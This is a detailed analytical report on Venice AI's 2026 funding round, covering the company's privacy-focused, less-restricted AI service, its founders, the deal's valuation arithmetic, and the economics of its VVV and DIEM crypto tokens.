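# Venice AI's $65 Million Funding Round at a $1 Billion Valuation

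## Venice AI and the July 2026 announcement

On 1 July 2026 Venice AI, a two-year-old company that runs a chatbot and sells access to AI models, announced that it had raised $65 million from outside investors at a valuation of $1 billion. Venice promises not to store what its users write, and it applies fewer content restrictions than ChatGPT and other mainstream services. Its founder and chief executive, Erik Voorhees, became known for his work in cryptocurrency. He gave the terms in a thread on X, and The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reported them the same day.

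Dragonfly, a crypto-focused investment firm, led the round. North Island Ventures, Coinbase Ventures (the investment arm of the crypto exchange Coinbase), F-Prime, Archetype, Liquid2 Ventures and Morgan Creek also took part, as did others The Block did not name. One of those was probably Founders' Co-op, a Seattle fund on the longer list in SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

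The deal is a Series A, the usual name for a young company's first large sale of shares to venture capital funds. Many startups have taken smaller sums from outsiders by that stage, but Venice had taken none. When the service opened in May 2024, The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024) described Voorhees as the sole investor and reported his view that the company did not need external funding.

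Venice's $1 billion valuation also makes it a unicorn, investors' slang for a private startup worth at least that much. TechCrunch used the word, according to The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly*. The figure is the value the company put on its shares when it announced the deal, not a stock market price. The investors received crypto tokens as well as shares.

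A crypto token is a digital unit whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Holders can trade tokens on exchanges like shares, but a token does not necessarily give its holder a stake in the company that issued it. Venice's main token, VVV, had traded openly for about 18 months before the round, so the public could bet on Venice before the venture funds did. Voorhees presents this order as deliberate. He said most crypto projects sell tokens to venture funds on undisclosed terms and promise to find users later.

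Venice plans to spend the money on its first data centre, expansion into new markets, acquisitions, hiring and winning more customers. An unrelated company also called Venice, which sells software for controlling access to corporate systems, raised a $25 million Series A in February 2026 (Venice Security, 2026). Some startup databases list the two companies as one.

### What Venice sells

To a consumer, Venice looks much like ChatGPT: a user types a question or asks for a picture on the website or phone app and gets an answer. In 2024 Voorhees said a newcomer could start in under five seconds without opening an account. The main visible difference is that Venice offers more than 200 models from many developers, while OpenAI's app offers OpenAI's own. The models cover text, images, video and audio, and users can choose among them by how strictly they moderate content and how much privacy they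 provide. Earlier conversations are stored on the user's device and, the company says, not on its servers. A paid subscription adds features such as end-to-end encryption for some models.

In each case, Venice supplies inference, which means running a finished model to answer a request. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using very large amounts of data. For a leading model, this requires enormous spending before the first customer arrives, whereas the cost of inference rises with use, since every answer occupies a processor for a while. A firm that sells inference on models trained by others can therefore start small, as Venice did with six employees at its launch.

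The catalogue contains two kinds of model, and the difference between them affects nearly every promise Venice makes. The first kind is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. Venice and most of the press call these models "open-source", a looser term, since a developer can release a model's parameters while keeping its training data secret. Venice runs these models itself, on processors it has so far rented, so it can decide what the machines record and which content filters to leave out.

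A closed model runs only through its developer or through hosts that the developer has licensed. Venice offers closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic by passing on each request without the customer's name and returning the model's answer. The developer or its licensed host still has to process the text of the request, and the developer can change its rules or end the arrangement. Venice operates the Llama models in its catalogue itself but resells Anthropic's, and a customer who switches from one to the other may notice only a different name in a menu.

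Developers buy the same inference through an API, or application programming interface, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. A company that wants a chatbot in its own app, for example, can send each question to Venice's API and receive the answer back, paying according to use. One connection gives access to the whole catalogue, so developers don't need a separate account with each model's maker. Instead of paying for each request, they can also buy VVV and lock it up to reserve a share of Venice's computing capacity.

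The API matters to Voorhees's plans because he wants Venice to serve "several billion AI agents", programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks such as researching a purchase or writing and testing code. Agents would buy Venice's services through the API instead of using a chat window, and an agent can send hundreds of requests where a person would type one.

### The founders

Voorhees came across Bitcoin in 2011, when he was involved in the Free State Project, a movement that encourages libertarians to settle in New Hampshire. He did marketing for BitInstant, an early Bitcoin company, and in 2012 launched Satoshi Dice, a gambling site that took bets in bitcoin. The site once accounted for half of all Bitcoin transactions, according to CoinDesk's profile *Erik Voorhees* (2024). He sold it in 2013 for bitcoin then worth $11.5 million. The following year he paid $50,000 to settle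 allegations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that he had sold shares in the site without registering them.

He started his next company, ShapeShift, in 2014 after the exchange Mt. Gox failed. Customers used it to swap one cryptocurrency for another, and unlike many exchanges it let them do so without identifying themselves. Venice applies a similar idea to AI, which is that a company can't lose or hand over personal data it never collected. ShapeShift's record shows that this kind of privacy can also protect criminals. In 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* traced nearly $90 million in suspected criminal proceeds through crypto exchanges, and found that ShapeShift had processed more of the money than any other exchange with a presence in the United States.

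Jesse Proudman, Venice's co-founder, president and chief technology officer, was a classmate of Voorhees at the University of Puget Sound in Tacoma, Washington. He founded Blue Box, which ran private cloud computing for other businesses, and sold it to IBM in 2015. He then started Strix Leviathan, a crypto trading startup that spun out an investing service called Makara. When the investment company Betterment bought Makara in 2022, Proudman moved to Betterment, where he was a vice president for about three years. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reports that he began building Venice on nights and weekends in 2024, while still at Betterment. He joined Venice full-time in March 2025. Unlike Voorhees, he has already built a business on running servers, which is relevant because Venice is about to stop renting its processors and buy its own.

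Axios (2024) described the first version of Venice as a consumer app built on an open model from Nous. Voorhees said at the time that Venice was not a crypto app, although customers could pay over a blockchain and anyone who held the token of Morpheus, a decentralised AI network, received a free Pro account. Venice launched its own token within a year, and by July 2026 Voorhees was calling Venice the largest company by revenue where AI and "cryptoeconomics" meet. The staff grew from six people at the launch to about 15 in mid-2025 and about 45 a year later. They work remotely, and the company has no office.

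### Why Voorhees started it, and why investors joined

Voorhees had argued for years for "the separation of money and state", his phrase for currency that no government controls. His essay for Venice's launch extended the idea to AI, comparing the separation of church and state with a separation of the state and artificial intelligence, according to Axios's summary. But the passage Axios quoted criticised companies. Voorhees wrote that leading AI apps subject their users to "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship", and asked whether people were talking to an AI or to "a multi-billion dollar bias simulator". Venice, by contrast, would not censor conversations or add its own political slant.

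A service could address one of these complaints without the other. A chatbot might keep no records, for example, but still refuse to discuss drugs or weapons. Voorhees connects the two by arguing that if a few companies hold everyone's conversations and also decide what the models may say, a government that wants to watch or silence people has to pressure only those companies.

By the time of the funding round, he was arguing that surveillance of users' thoughts was becoming the AI industry's defining risk, ahead of increasingly powerful models or job losses. Venice accordingly calls itself an "AI safety company". This is an unusual use of the term, since most people who work in AI safety try to stop models from causing harm or helping others cause it. GeekWire pointed out that a service with fewer restrictions raises the same questions about misuse that led its competitors to adopt guardrails.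 Proudman responded that Venice has some safeguards against abuse and illegal activity.

Proudman makes the more practical case for privacy. People now ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles, pay negotiations and relationships, and a few firms store these conversations in their databases. A hacker, an employee with a grudge, a subpoena or a change in government policy could each expose them, and users could do little about it afterwards. This argument holds even if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic behaves well today, so it is harder to dismiss than Voorhees's talk of Orwell when he launched the product. However, it assumes that Venice keeps no such database itself.

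Some of the investors share the politics. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, called Venice "important infrastructure for freedom", though his company's investment arm was buying into the round. *Self-Sovereign Intelligence* (2026), the fund Archetype's essay on its decision to invest, presents Venice as the heir of Bitcoin. Archetype argues that Bitcoin let people own their money, encryption let them own their speech, and private AI would let them own their thoughts. According to the essay, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes earlier in 2026 to shut off its Fable 5 model, and millions of users lost it at once. Archetype's remedy is a service built on open-weight models, which no single laboratory can withdraw.

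That is a good argument for open-weight models but a weaker one for Venice. An order to a developer cannot recall model parameters that people have already downloaded. But Venice also sells Anthropic's models, and an order like the one Archetype describes would cut off Venice's customers along with everyone else. Customers reach even the open-weight models through one company's servers, and a government could direct an order at that company. Customers would then have to find another host or run the models on their own hardware. Venice adds convenience and a choice of many models, so losing any one of them matters less.

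Venice wanted no outside money in 2024, but two years later it raised $65 million, even though it was, by its own account, profitable. Voorhees said he wants to build a mass-market app for "at least a few hundred million people" and that "doing so requires capital." Proudman wants the app to sit on users' phones next to ChatGPT and Claude. Venice reported 3.5 million registered users at the time of the announcement, not all of them necessarily active, so the goal is roughly a hundred times that number.

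## What the investors received for $65 million

For $65 million, the investors got 8.98% of Venice's shares, a grant of 1.5 million VVV, and warrants to buy another 5 million VVV over the next eight years. Voorhees, who set out these terms, said exercising every warrant would cost the investors about $66.5 million more, The Block reported. That would bring the total raised to about $131.5 million. Only the first $65 million is certain and available for the data centre now.

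A shareholder owns part of the company, including its cash, equipment and future profit. Forster and Koh (2026) point out in *Venice*, an analysis for the crypto investment firm Spartan, that holders of the VVV token have no claim on the company's assets and no vote in running it. The new investors hold both shares and tokens, while the people who bought VVV on exchanges hold only tokens.

### How the warrants and the lock-up work

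A warrant is a right, but not an obligation, to buy an asset later at a price fixed now. CoinList (2025), a platform for token sales, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a submission that token warrants often include an expiry date and a schedule for releasing the tokens.

The warrants let investors buy VVV at $13.30 a token ($66.5 million divided by 5 million tokens). VVV traded at $13.80 on the day of the announcement, according to The Defiant, so each warrant was "in the money", meaning an investor able to use it that day would have paid 50 cents less than the token was worth. If VVV trades at $20 in 2029, an investor gains $6.70 a token, but if it trades at $8, the investor leaves the warrant unused and loses nothing on it.

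Venice takes the other side of that deal. If the token trades at $20, Venice sells it for $13.30, below the market price. If the token trades at $8, Venice keeps it and receives no money.

The warrant price of $13.30 was therefore 3.6% below the market price on 1 July. But VVV had jumped 11.6% in the previous 24 hours, and the warrant price was roughly 7.5% above the market price of about $12.37 a day earlier. A fair comparison would use the market price on the day the two sides agreed the terms, but the reports of Voorhees's thread don't give that date. The date could make a large difference because VVV had risen more than 700% since the start of the year. A warrant price agreed in the spring might have looked expensive at the time.

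The investors can't receive any tokens in the first year. The tokens then vest linearly, becoming available at a steady rate over the next three years. If the schedule began with the announcement, the first tokens become available in July 2027 and the last in July 2030. The warrants would run until mid-2034, giving the investors about four years after the last release to decide whether to exercise them.

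Voorhees estimated that this would bring just under 6,000 VVV of selling a day, which is 6.5 million tokens divided by the 1,095 days in three years (5,936). He put that at about 0.2% of daily trading volume, which implies that about 3 million VVV, worth about $41 million, changed hands each day.

That figure is the rate at which tokens become available, and the investors may sell faster or slower. The grant releases about 1,370 tokens a day regardless of price. The investors receive the other 4,570 or so only if they pay for them, and they have a reason to wait, because once they pay, they can no longer choose not to buy if the price falls. If they held everything until 2030 and then sold together, they would put 6.5 million tokens on the market, more than two days' worth of trading at the July rate.

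Trading volume has also changed since July. On 19 October 2026, InsideBitcoins' *Venice Token (VVV) Price, Chart & Market Cap* recorded $42.81 million of trades in 24 hours at a price of $24.18, or about 1.8 million tokens. A release of 5,936 tokens a day is about 0.3% of that volume. Voorhees's broader point that a steady release on this scale would be hard to notice in the market holds at either figure.

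### What the $1 billion figure means

In a simple funding round, dividing the price paid by the fraction of the company sold gives the value of the whole company. If 8.98% of Venice cost $65 million, the company was worth about $724 million, 28% below the $1 billion Venice announced. At a $1 billion valuation, the same stake would have cost $89.8 million, which is $24.8 million more than the investors paid.

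Even $724 million is too high if some of the cash paid for tokens. At $13.80 each, the 1.5 million granted tokens were worth $20.7 million. Subtracting that leaves $44.3 million for the shares and an implied valuation of about $493 million. But a buyer would normally pay less for a token that can't be sold for a year or more, since its price could collapse in the meantime. If the lock-up halved the value of the grant, the implied valuation would be about $609 million. Each $1 million of the cash assigned to tokens lowers the implied valuation by about $11 million. Neither side has published how it divided the money between shares and tokens.

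The warrants lower the figure further, though it is hard to say by how much. Exercising them on 1 July would have yielded only $2.5 million (50 cents on each of 5 million tokens), but most of their value comes from the holders' right to wait years for a higher price. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard tool for pricing such rights, depends heavily on how much the price swings. With assumed volatility of 100% a year and an interest rate of 4%, it gives about $12 a warrant, or $60 million in all. At 60% volatility, the total is about $46 million.

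Adding either result to the grant gives more than the entire $65 million, which would mean the shares had a negative price. Neither side can have valued the tokens that way, because the formula applies to an asset that people can trade freely at the market price. These investors have to wait at least a year and would then struggle to sell millions of tokens without pushing the price down. The formula still shows that the warrants were worth far more than the $2.5 million they would have yielded on the day.

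The gap between $724 million and $1 billion may come from whether the valuation includes the newly invested cash (post-money) or excludes it (pre-money). The Block and GeekWire reported the $1 billion figure without specifying which it was. Payne listed it as post-money in *Crypto Private Financings Snapshot*, a weekly bulletin from the advisory firm Architect Partners, but gave no basis for this.

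The investors got 8.98% of the company, well above the share implied by a $1 billion valuation, whether pre-money or post-money. If $1 billion was the post-money value, $65 million should have bought 6.5%. If it was the pre-money value, the company was worth $1.065 billion after the deal, and $65 million should have bought 6.1%.

In coverage of the round, neither Voorhees nor Dragonfly explains how they arrived at $1 billion. The published terms imply only that the investors paid a price that values Venice's shares at no more than about $724 million, and at less if the tokens are assigned any value.

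Those shares are partly a stake in VVV itself. Voorhees said Venice owned more than 30 million of the roughly 80 million tokens. At $13.80 each, that holding had a market value of at least $414 million, more than half of the $724 million. On paper, the investors valued everything else Venice owned, including the app, the brand, the customers and the new cash, at about $310 million. Venice couldn't sell 30 million tokens at anything close to the quoted price, so the holding is really worth less and the business accounts for more of the valuation.

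The treasury also ties the value of the shares to the volatile price of VVV. At the 19 October price of $24.18, 30 million VVV was worth about $725 million, slightly more than the value of the whole company under the terms of the deal less than four months earlier.

### How the tokens gained value after the deal

VVV reached about $34 in September 2026, and InsideBitcoins gives its record as $34.53. By 19 October it had fallen to $24.18. The table shows what the investors' tokens would be worth without a lock-up at these prices and at $10, which is below the $13.30 warrant price. The warrant column shows the profit after paying that price for each token.

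| Price of VVV | Grant of 1.5 million | Profit on 5 million warrants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 (hypothetical) | $15.0 million | $0 | $15.0 million |
| $13.80 (1 July) | $20.7 million | $2.5 million | $23.2 million |
| $24.18 (19 October) | $36.3 million | $54.4 million | $90.7 million |
| $34.00 (September) | $51.0 million | $103.5 million | $154.5 million |

Each dollar that VVV rises above $13.30 adds $6.5 million to the value of the package, because the investors gain on both the grant and the warrants. Below $13.30, each dollar it falls costs them only $1.5 million, because they don't have to exercise the warrants.

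The September price was about two and a half times the July price, but the profit on the warrants was about 41 times as large. At the September price, the tokens alone were worth more than twice what the investors had paid for the entire package. These are paper gains, because the investors couldn't sell at $34 and can't sell anything before July 2027.

The price seems to have slipped a little further since then. In early November the German-language article *Venice Token* (2026) put VVV's gain for the year at about 1,250%. Voorhees's figure of more than 700% by 1 July implies that the token began the year at about $1.73 or less, so a 1,250% gain would put the price at $23 at most. At $23, the profit on the warrants would be $48.5 million.

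### Whether Venice sold the tokens too cheaply

Soon after the announcement, critics on X objected that the deal undervalued VVV. Voorhees replied that the deal could bring in $131 million for 6.5 million tokens locked for four years, according to The Defiant's *ShapeShift's Voorhees Defends Venice Token Terms After Critics Call Deal Underpriced*.

The $131 million also pays for 8.98% of the company. Counting those shares as worth nothing, as the reply does, gives a price of $20.23 a token, nearly 50% above the market price on 1 July. The actual price of the tokens is what remains after subtracting the value of the shares, which depends on what Venice is worth. The table assumes that the investors eventually exercise every warrant, so Venice receives the full $131.5 million.

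| Value of the whole company | Value of 8.98% | Left to pay for 6.5 million VVV | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $89.8 million | $41.7 million | $6.42 |
| $724 million | $65.0 million | $66.5 million | $10.23 |
| $465 million | $41.8 million | $89.7 million | $13.80 |
| Nothing | $0 | $131.5 million | $20.23 |

Voorhees's two claims are therefore hard to reconcile. If Venice was worth $1 billion, the investors are getting their tokens for less than half the market price, and if they are paying the full market price, Venice was worth less than $500 million. In the middle case, the $65 million pays for the shares and the later $66.5 million pays for all the tokens, which works out to $10.23 per token, a 26% discount.

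Some discount is reasonable because the investors have to wait for their tokens. The average wait is two and a half years, since the first tokens unlock after one year and only the last stay locked for four. Whether 26% is a fair discount for that wait is a matter of judgement, and a cautious buyer might well have asked for more because the token's price had risen eightfold in six months. The $1 billion valuation implies a discount of more than half, which is harder to defend.

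The critics have a stronger point about the word "could". Venice receives the second half of the $131 million only if the investors choose to pay it, and they have no reason to do so unless VVV trades above $13.30. If it stays below that price, Venice gets only $65 million and has still given away 1.5 million VVV. If it rises above that price and the investors pay, Venice sells them 5 million tokens for less than the market price. At $34, Venice would forgo $103.5 million. The money may also not arrive until 2034, which would make it worth less than the same amount today.

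Nobody setting terms in the summer knew that VVV would reach $34, so the later rise in the price doesn't prove the critics right. In mid-August Forster and Koh put the token's fully diluted value, its price multiplied by the total supply, at $1.1 billion, or around $13.60 for each of the roughly 81 million tokens issued. Seven weeks after the deal, the token's price was still only slightly above the warrants' exercise price. An investor who wanted only VVV could have bought it on an exchange for about the same price with no lock-up, but wouldn't have had the eight years that the warrants allowed for deciding whether to buy.

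### Why Venice sold shares and kept its treasury

Venice could have raised the $65 million without giving up any shares by selling about 4.7 million VVV at $13.80 each, roughly 16% of its treasury of 30 million. Voorhees ruled this out, saying "We don't want to sell the token" and adding that neither the company nor its team had ever sold any.

He had good financial reasons. Selling new shares brings in cash without adding tokens to the market. A sale of 4.7 million tokens would have equalled about a day and a half of all VVV trading, so Venice would probably have driven the price down as it sold. Other holders might have sold too, thinking the company no longer expected the price to rise. As the largest holder, Venice would have lost the most, because each $1 fall in the price cuts the market value of its treasury by more than $30 million.

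The deal still takes tokens out of Venice's treasury. The warrants let the investors buy up to 5 million VVV from it at a fixed price, and Voorhees said that Venice keeps whatever they don't buy. Including the grant, as many as 6.5 million tokens could leave the treasury, more than the 4.7 million Venice would have had to sell to raise the same cash in July. In return, Venice delays any effect on the market for at least a year, spreads the release over three more and may collect another $66.5 million. That is a defensible trade for a company that expects its token to rise, but Venice is still selling tokens, and the investors choose when to buy them.

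Voorhees, who faults other crypto projects for selling tokens on undisclosed terms, published the number of tokens, the cost of the warrants and the lock-up, so anyone could check the arithmetic. The complaint about cheap tokens is based on those figures.

He argued that selling shares would also help people who own only VVV. Venice uses part of its revenue to buy tokens and burn (destroy) them, which reduces the supply. He said that owning processors should cost less than renting them, and that higher margins would make larger burns feasible. The benefit to token holders therefore depends on the data centre lowering costs and on Venice spending some of the savings on VVV instead of keeping them for its shareholders, neither of which has happened yet.

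Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly has also defended combining shares and tokens. He argued on *The Chopping Block*, a podcast that Unchained publishes, that Venice is fundamentally different from arrangements like that of Uniswap Labs, the company behind a large crypto exchange with its own token. Dragonfly's position is unusually comfortable because it and its fellow investors hold 8.98% of the company as well as the token grant and warrants, so they profit whether Venice's success mainly raises the value of the company or the token.

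## The VVV and DIEM tokens, and the dispute with token holders

VVV holders can trade the token or stake it by depositing it with a program on the blockchain in return for newly issued VVV. They can then lock the staked VVV to create a second token, DIEM, which pays for AI models used through Venice's API. Both tokens run on Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Neither token is a share in Venice, and many VVV holders objected when the company sold shares to outsiders in July 2026.

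### From VVV to DIEM and back

A holder who stakes 1,000 VVV receives 1,000 staked VVV (sVVV) and a share of the new VVV that Venice issues. All new VVV goes to stakers, according to Venice's *How does VVV staking yield work?*. Own Your Mind, a research site on decentralised AI whose author owns VVV, reported in *DIEM* that holders had locked 8.26 million VVV to create DIEM in late April 2026, about a quarter of all staked VVV. That implies about 33 million VVV were staked. Venice was then issuing 6 million VVV a year, so stakers earned roughly 18% a year. Venice scheduled a cut to 2 million a year for October, at which rate the same 33 million would earn about 6%.

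Venice pays this yield in new tokens, not with money from customers, and each new token dilutes the existing ones. If all holders staked, each would end the year with more VVV but the same share of the supply. Since many don't, the yield moves value from people who leave their VVV on an exchange to people who stake it.

To create DIEM, or "mint" it, the holder locks some of the staked VVV. The amount needed for one DIEM depends on how many DIEM already exist, and Own Your Mind gives the formula:

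sVVV per DIEM = 90 × e^(2 × (S/T)³)

S is the number of DIEM in existence, T is a target Venice sets, and e is the constant 2.718... At DIEM's launch, Venice set the target at 38,000 and created 10,000 DIEM for itself. With those numbers the formula gives 93.34, which matches the launch rate in Venice's *What is the Mint Rate and where can I check it?*. The table applies the formula to the original target and the higher one Venice announced in July 2026.

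| DIEM in existence | sVVV per DIEM, target 38,000 | sVVV per DIEM, target 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93 | 93 |
| 20,000 | 120 | 116 |
| 30,000 | 241 | 209 |
| 35,000 | 429 | 344 |
| 38,000 | 665 | 500 |
| 40,000 | 928 | 665 |

Early creators therefore locked far less than later ones, and the amount climbs steeply once supply nears the target. Venice can reduce the amount by raising the target, and it scheduled four increases of 500 between 3 August and 14 September, according to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of the company's blog posts. Own Your Mind's *Minting DIEM is about to get cheaper* (2026) reported that after the first increase there were about 36,800 DIEM, and creating another took about 518 sVVV, down from about 685 in April. Our holder could then have created one DIEM from 1,000 sVVV. With the same supply and a target of 40,000, each DIEM would take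 about 427 sVVV, so the holder could create two.

The locked sVVV keeps earning 80% of the normal yield, and Venice takes the other 20%. The holder now stakes the DIEM and receives $1 of API credit a day for each one, according to Venice's description of the token. Ten staked DIEM therefore provide $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. Some reports leave out the daily renewal. The Block, for instance, described each DIEM as providing $1 of credit that never expires. The right to daily credit lasts indefinitely, but unused credit does not carry over, according to Own Your Mind, so DIEM suits software that runs constantly better than a person who needs a lot of computing one week a month.

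A holder with no use for the credit can sell the DIEM and keep the claim on the locked VVV. To recover all of that VVV, the holder must burn as many DIEM as they created, according to Venice's *How do I unlock my sVVV after minting DIEM?*. Burning half of them releases part of the collateral. Unstaking then takes seven days.

Selling newly created DIEM is therefore like borrowing against VVV, except that the debt is owed in DIEM instead of dollars. DIEM cost about $340 in mid-February 2026 and $1,362 in August. Someone who created and sold one in February would have had to pay about four times the sale price to buy one back in August and unlock the collateral. Own Your Mind compares this position to short selling and warns that a sudden rise in demand could force many such sellers to buy at once.

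Venice also controls what the credit is worth, because it sets the prices of its models. If it doubled them, each DIEM would still provide $1 a day but buy half as much. Own Your Mind found no requirement for Venice to hold a vote of token holders or wait before changing the prices, the DIEM target or the issue of new VVV. In April, Own Your Mind also counted 29,340 staked DIEM, while the listed network capacity was 18,148 a day. Venice had not explained how it would serve everyone if they all spent their credit, though the capacity figure may measure something else.

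### Creating a DIEM against buying one

In August 2026 Forster and Koh, the Spartan analysts, compared the two ways to get a DIEM. Creating one required staking $6,283 of VVV, while buying one on the market cost $1,362. They concluded that buying was 4.6 times as capital-efficient for someone who only wants computing.

The division is right, but the two sums are different kinds of cost. The buyer spends $1,362 and gets $365 of credit a year, so the purchase pays for itself after 1,362 days, or 3.7 years, if the buyer uses all the credit. The buyer can also resell the DIEM at the market price. The creator spends nothing outright and gets the VVV back later, as Forster and Koh acknowledge, but until then can't sell it and gives up a fifth of the staking yield.

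At about $13.60 per VVV, the collateral was roughly 462 tokens. With 3 million new VVV shared among 33 million staked each year, those tokens would earn about 42 VVV a year, and Venice would keep 8.4 of them, worth $114. For someone who planned to hold and stake VVV anyway, giving up $114 of yield for $365 of credit is a good bargain.

A software company that wants cheap inference and has no opinion about VVV would have to buy $6,283 of the volatile token. A 10% fall in the price would cost it $628, more than a year and a half of credit. Forster and Koh's advice holds for that customer. They expect creating DIEM to become even less attractive as Venice issues less VVV, because the collateral will earn less while the holder waits.

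### The launch and the insider allegations

Venice launched VVV on 27 January 2025 with a supply of 100 million tokens. Half were for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens. Jaupi reported in *Erik Voorhees’ Venice AI Launches VVV Token* that 25 million were for wallets holding AI agents and certain other tokens on Base, and 25 million for more than 100,000 early Venice users. Venice said it kept 35 million for itself, put 10 million in a fund for outside developers and projects, and set aside 5 million to make trading easier.

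Coinbase listed VVV on the day it launched, which it rarely does for a new token. The launch came during intense interest in the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose model Venice offered. VVV reached $16, which valued the full supply at $1.6 billion.

By that Tuesday night, the mood had changed. Malwa (2025) reported in *Venice AI’s VVV Drops 50% as Insider Trading Concerns Swirl* that two contributors to Aerodrome Finance, an exchange on Base and Venice's launch partner, had bought VVV soon after it began trading there and before it was announced. Their position grew from $50,000 to $1 million in under an hour. As these and other reports of insider profits spread, VVV fell by as much as 50%.

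Aerodrome replied that its monitoring had flagged the trades within 30 minutes, that they were a small percentage of the activity around the launch, and that it had suspended both people within three hours of the launch. The suspensions make it credible that people with early knowledge traded on it, which is the central allegation. But both people were Aerodrome contributors, and the reported trades don't show that anyone at Venice sold tokens. Voorhees said in July 2026 that neither Venice nor its team had ever sold VVV, which addresses the suspicion about Venice but not the trades by Aerodrome's contributors.

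The airdrop also reached fewer people than its size suggested. On 12 March 2025 Venice burned 33,539,739 VVV, consisting of the unclaimed airdrop tokens and a further 1% of the supply it had bought back, according to Venice's *Why has the VVV total supply changed since the token generation event?*. Own Your Mind's *Venice project review* puts the unclaimed part at 32.6 million, so about 65% of the airdrop went unclaimed. The burn raised every remaining holder's share of the supply, and it benefited Venice most, whose 35 million tokens went from 35% of the original supply to more than half of what remained.

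### Why Venice added DIEM and cut issuance

At first, staking VVV gave customers direct use of Venice's computing capacity in proportion to their share of all staked VVV, so a customer's allowance shrank whenever others staked more. Forster and Koh still described this arrangement as current in August 2026, but Venice's pages now list only earning yield and creating DIEM as uses for staked VVV.

AMBCrypto's *AI token VVV rallies as Venice expands* reported in May 2026 Voorhees's explanation that the old allowance was "too volatile to be useful for serious people needing inference over time." DIEM fixed the allowance at $1 a day. Venice presented the plan to VVV holders in July 2025, before any public announcement, in a change log that promised a "compute marketplace" (Venice, 2025). It launched DIEM on 20 August and confirmed the launch the following week (Venice, 2025). According to Own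 Your Mind's reconstruction from blockchain records, the supply passed 30,000 DIEM within hours, while the sVVV needed for each one rose from 90 to about 370.

Voorhees was answering critics who thought DIEM would harm VVV. One of them pointed out that a customer who pays with DIEM, unlike a subscriber, brings Venice no new cash, and predicted that Venice would have to sell VVV if it ever ran short or wanted to expand. Voorhees explained why customers needed a stable unit but didn't address the cash problem, which is real. If holders staked all 36,800 DIEM that existed in early August and spent every dollar, Venice would supply $13.4 million of inference a year, at its own prices, without being paid for it at the time. Some of that would go to Venice itself if it still held the DIEM it created at launch. Two months after the criticism, Venice needed money to expand and raised it by selling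 shares together with a grant of VVV and warrants to buy more.

On the day DIEM launched, Venice cut the issue of new VVV from 14 million a year to 10 million. Further cuts took it to 8 million that autumn, 6 million in February 2026, 5 million in May and 3 million in July, and a cut to 2 million is due on 1 October. Venice's *What is the new inflation and staking model after the DIEM launch?* and the company's change log from the time both give the starting figure as 14 million, though one of Venice's help pages gives it as 10 million. Annual issuance falls from 14% of the supply at the launch to about 2.5% under the October rate. The cuts help holders who don't stake, since their share of the total shrinks more slowly, but reduce the yield of those who do.

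### Three kinds of burn

Venice burns the VVV it buys by sending it to a blockchain address that nobody controls. It does this in three ways:

- It makes discretionary burns, choosing how much revenue to spend on them.
- It burns $2, $5 or $10 of VVV for each new subscription, depending on the plan. Venice (2026) announced these amounts in May as an increase.
- It spends $5 of every $100 of API credit that customers buy, a rule it announced on 17 July 2026.

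The second and third kinds of burn run automatically, and Venice publishes a tracker that links to each transaction, according to *Venice's automatic VVV burns raise new token governance questions*, an analysis by the access security firm NHI Mgmt Group. Anyone can therefore check that a burn took place, but the tracker can't show whether Venice will continue the burns.

Venice often says that more than 33.7 million VVV have been burned, including in its announcement of the funding round. More than 99% of that total was burned in a single batch in March 2025, which consisted mostly of unclaimed tokens. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Venice paid about $1.35 million for the roughly 180,000 VVV removed in discretionary burns, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *VVV automatic burns*. Those tokens were about 0.2% of the supply.

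Forster and Koh multiplied the July 2026 burns by 12 to get about $5.4 million a year. Of this, 60% was discretionary, 21% came from new subscriptions and 19% from API credit. The API credit rule began only on 17 July, so if they used the amounts Venice actually burned that month, their figure includes only about half a month of API credit burns. With a full month, the annual total would be closer to $6.5 million.

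They then correctly calculated that VVV's fully diluted value of $1.1 billion was 204 times the burns. They also said it was 18.5 times Venice's annualized revenue of $70 million, but the correct multiple is 15.7. A multiple of 18.5 would require revenue of about $59 million. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they put annualized revenue above $100 million, which would make the multiple 11 or less.

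| What the token's value is compared with | Yearly amount | Multiple at $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All burns, at July's rate | $5.4 million | 204 |
| Automatic burns only | $2.2 million | 509 |
| Revenue, lower figure | $70 million | 15.7 |
| Revenue, higher figure | $100 million | 11 |

A multiple of 204 means that Venice spends about half a cent a year on burns for each dollar of VVV's value. The revenue multiples look far more ordinary, but as Forster and Koh point out, they would measure VVV's value only if its holders owned all of Venice's revenue. At July's rate, Venice spends between 5% and 8% of its revenue on burns. VVV's price has also risen since the estimate. At the 19 October price of $24.18, about 81 million tokens were worth $1.96 billion, or 363 times the same burns.

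The burns have not stopped the supply from growing either. In *VVV Inflation Analysis*, the pseudonymous analyst MrNasdog (2026) projected in June that Venice would issue 780,000 VVV and burn about 50,000 over the next 90 days. At $13.60 a token, $5.4 million a year buys about 397,000 VVV, about a fifth of the 2 million due to be issued annually from October. A higher price widens the gap because the same money buys fewer tokens. At $24.18, Venice would have to spend about $48 million a year for burns to match issuance. Creating DIEM also takes some VVV off the market, but only until the holder burns the DIEM and reclaims the VVV.

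The use of DIEM also explains little of VVV's price. At $1,362 each, 36,800 DIEM were worth about $50 million, less than 5% of VVV's $1.1 billion value. Most of the rest must reflect hope that Venice will send much more money to VVV in the future, and the funding round made holders doubt that it would.

### What the token holders objected to

According to Forster and Koh, VVV holders broadly believed they were close to being shareholders. They didn't expect Venice to spend all its revenue on them, and accepted that it needed money for infrastructure and marketing. But they thought VVV was the main thing tying Venice's interests to theirs, so if the company did well, the gains would appear in the token.

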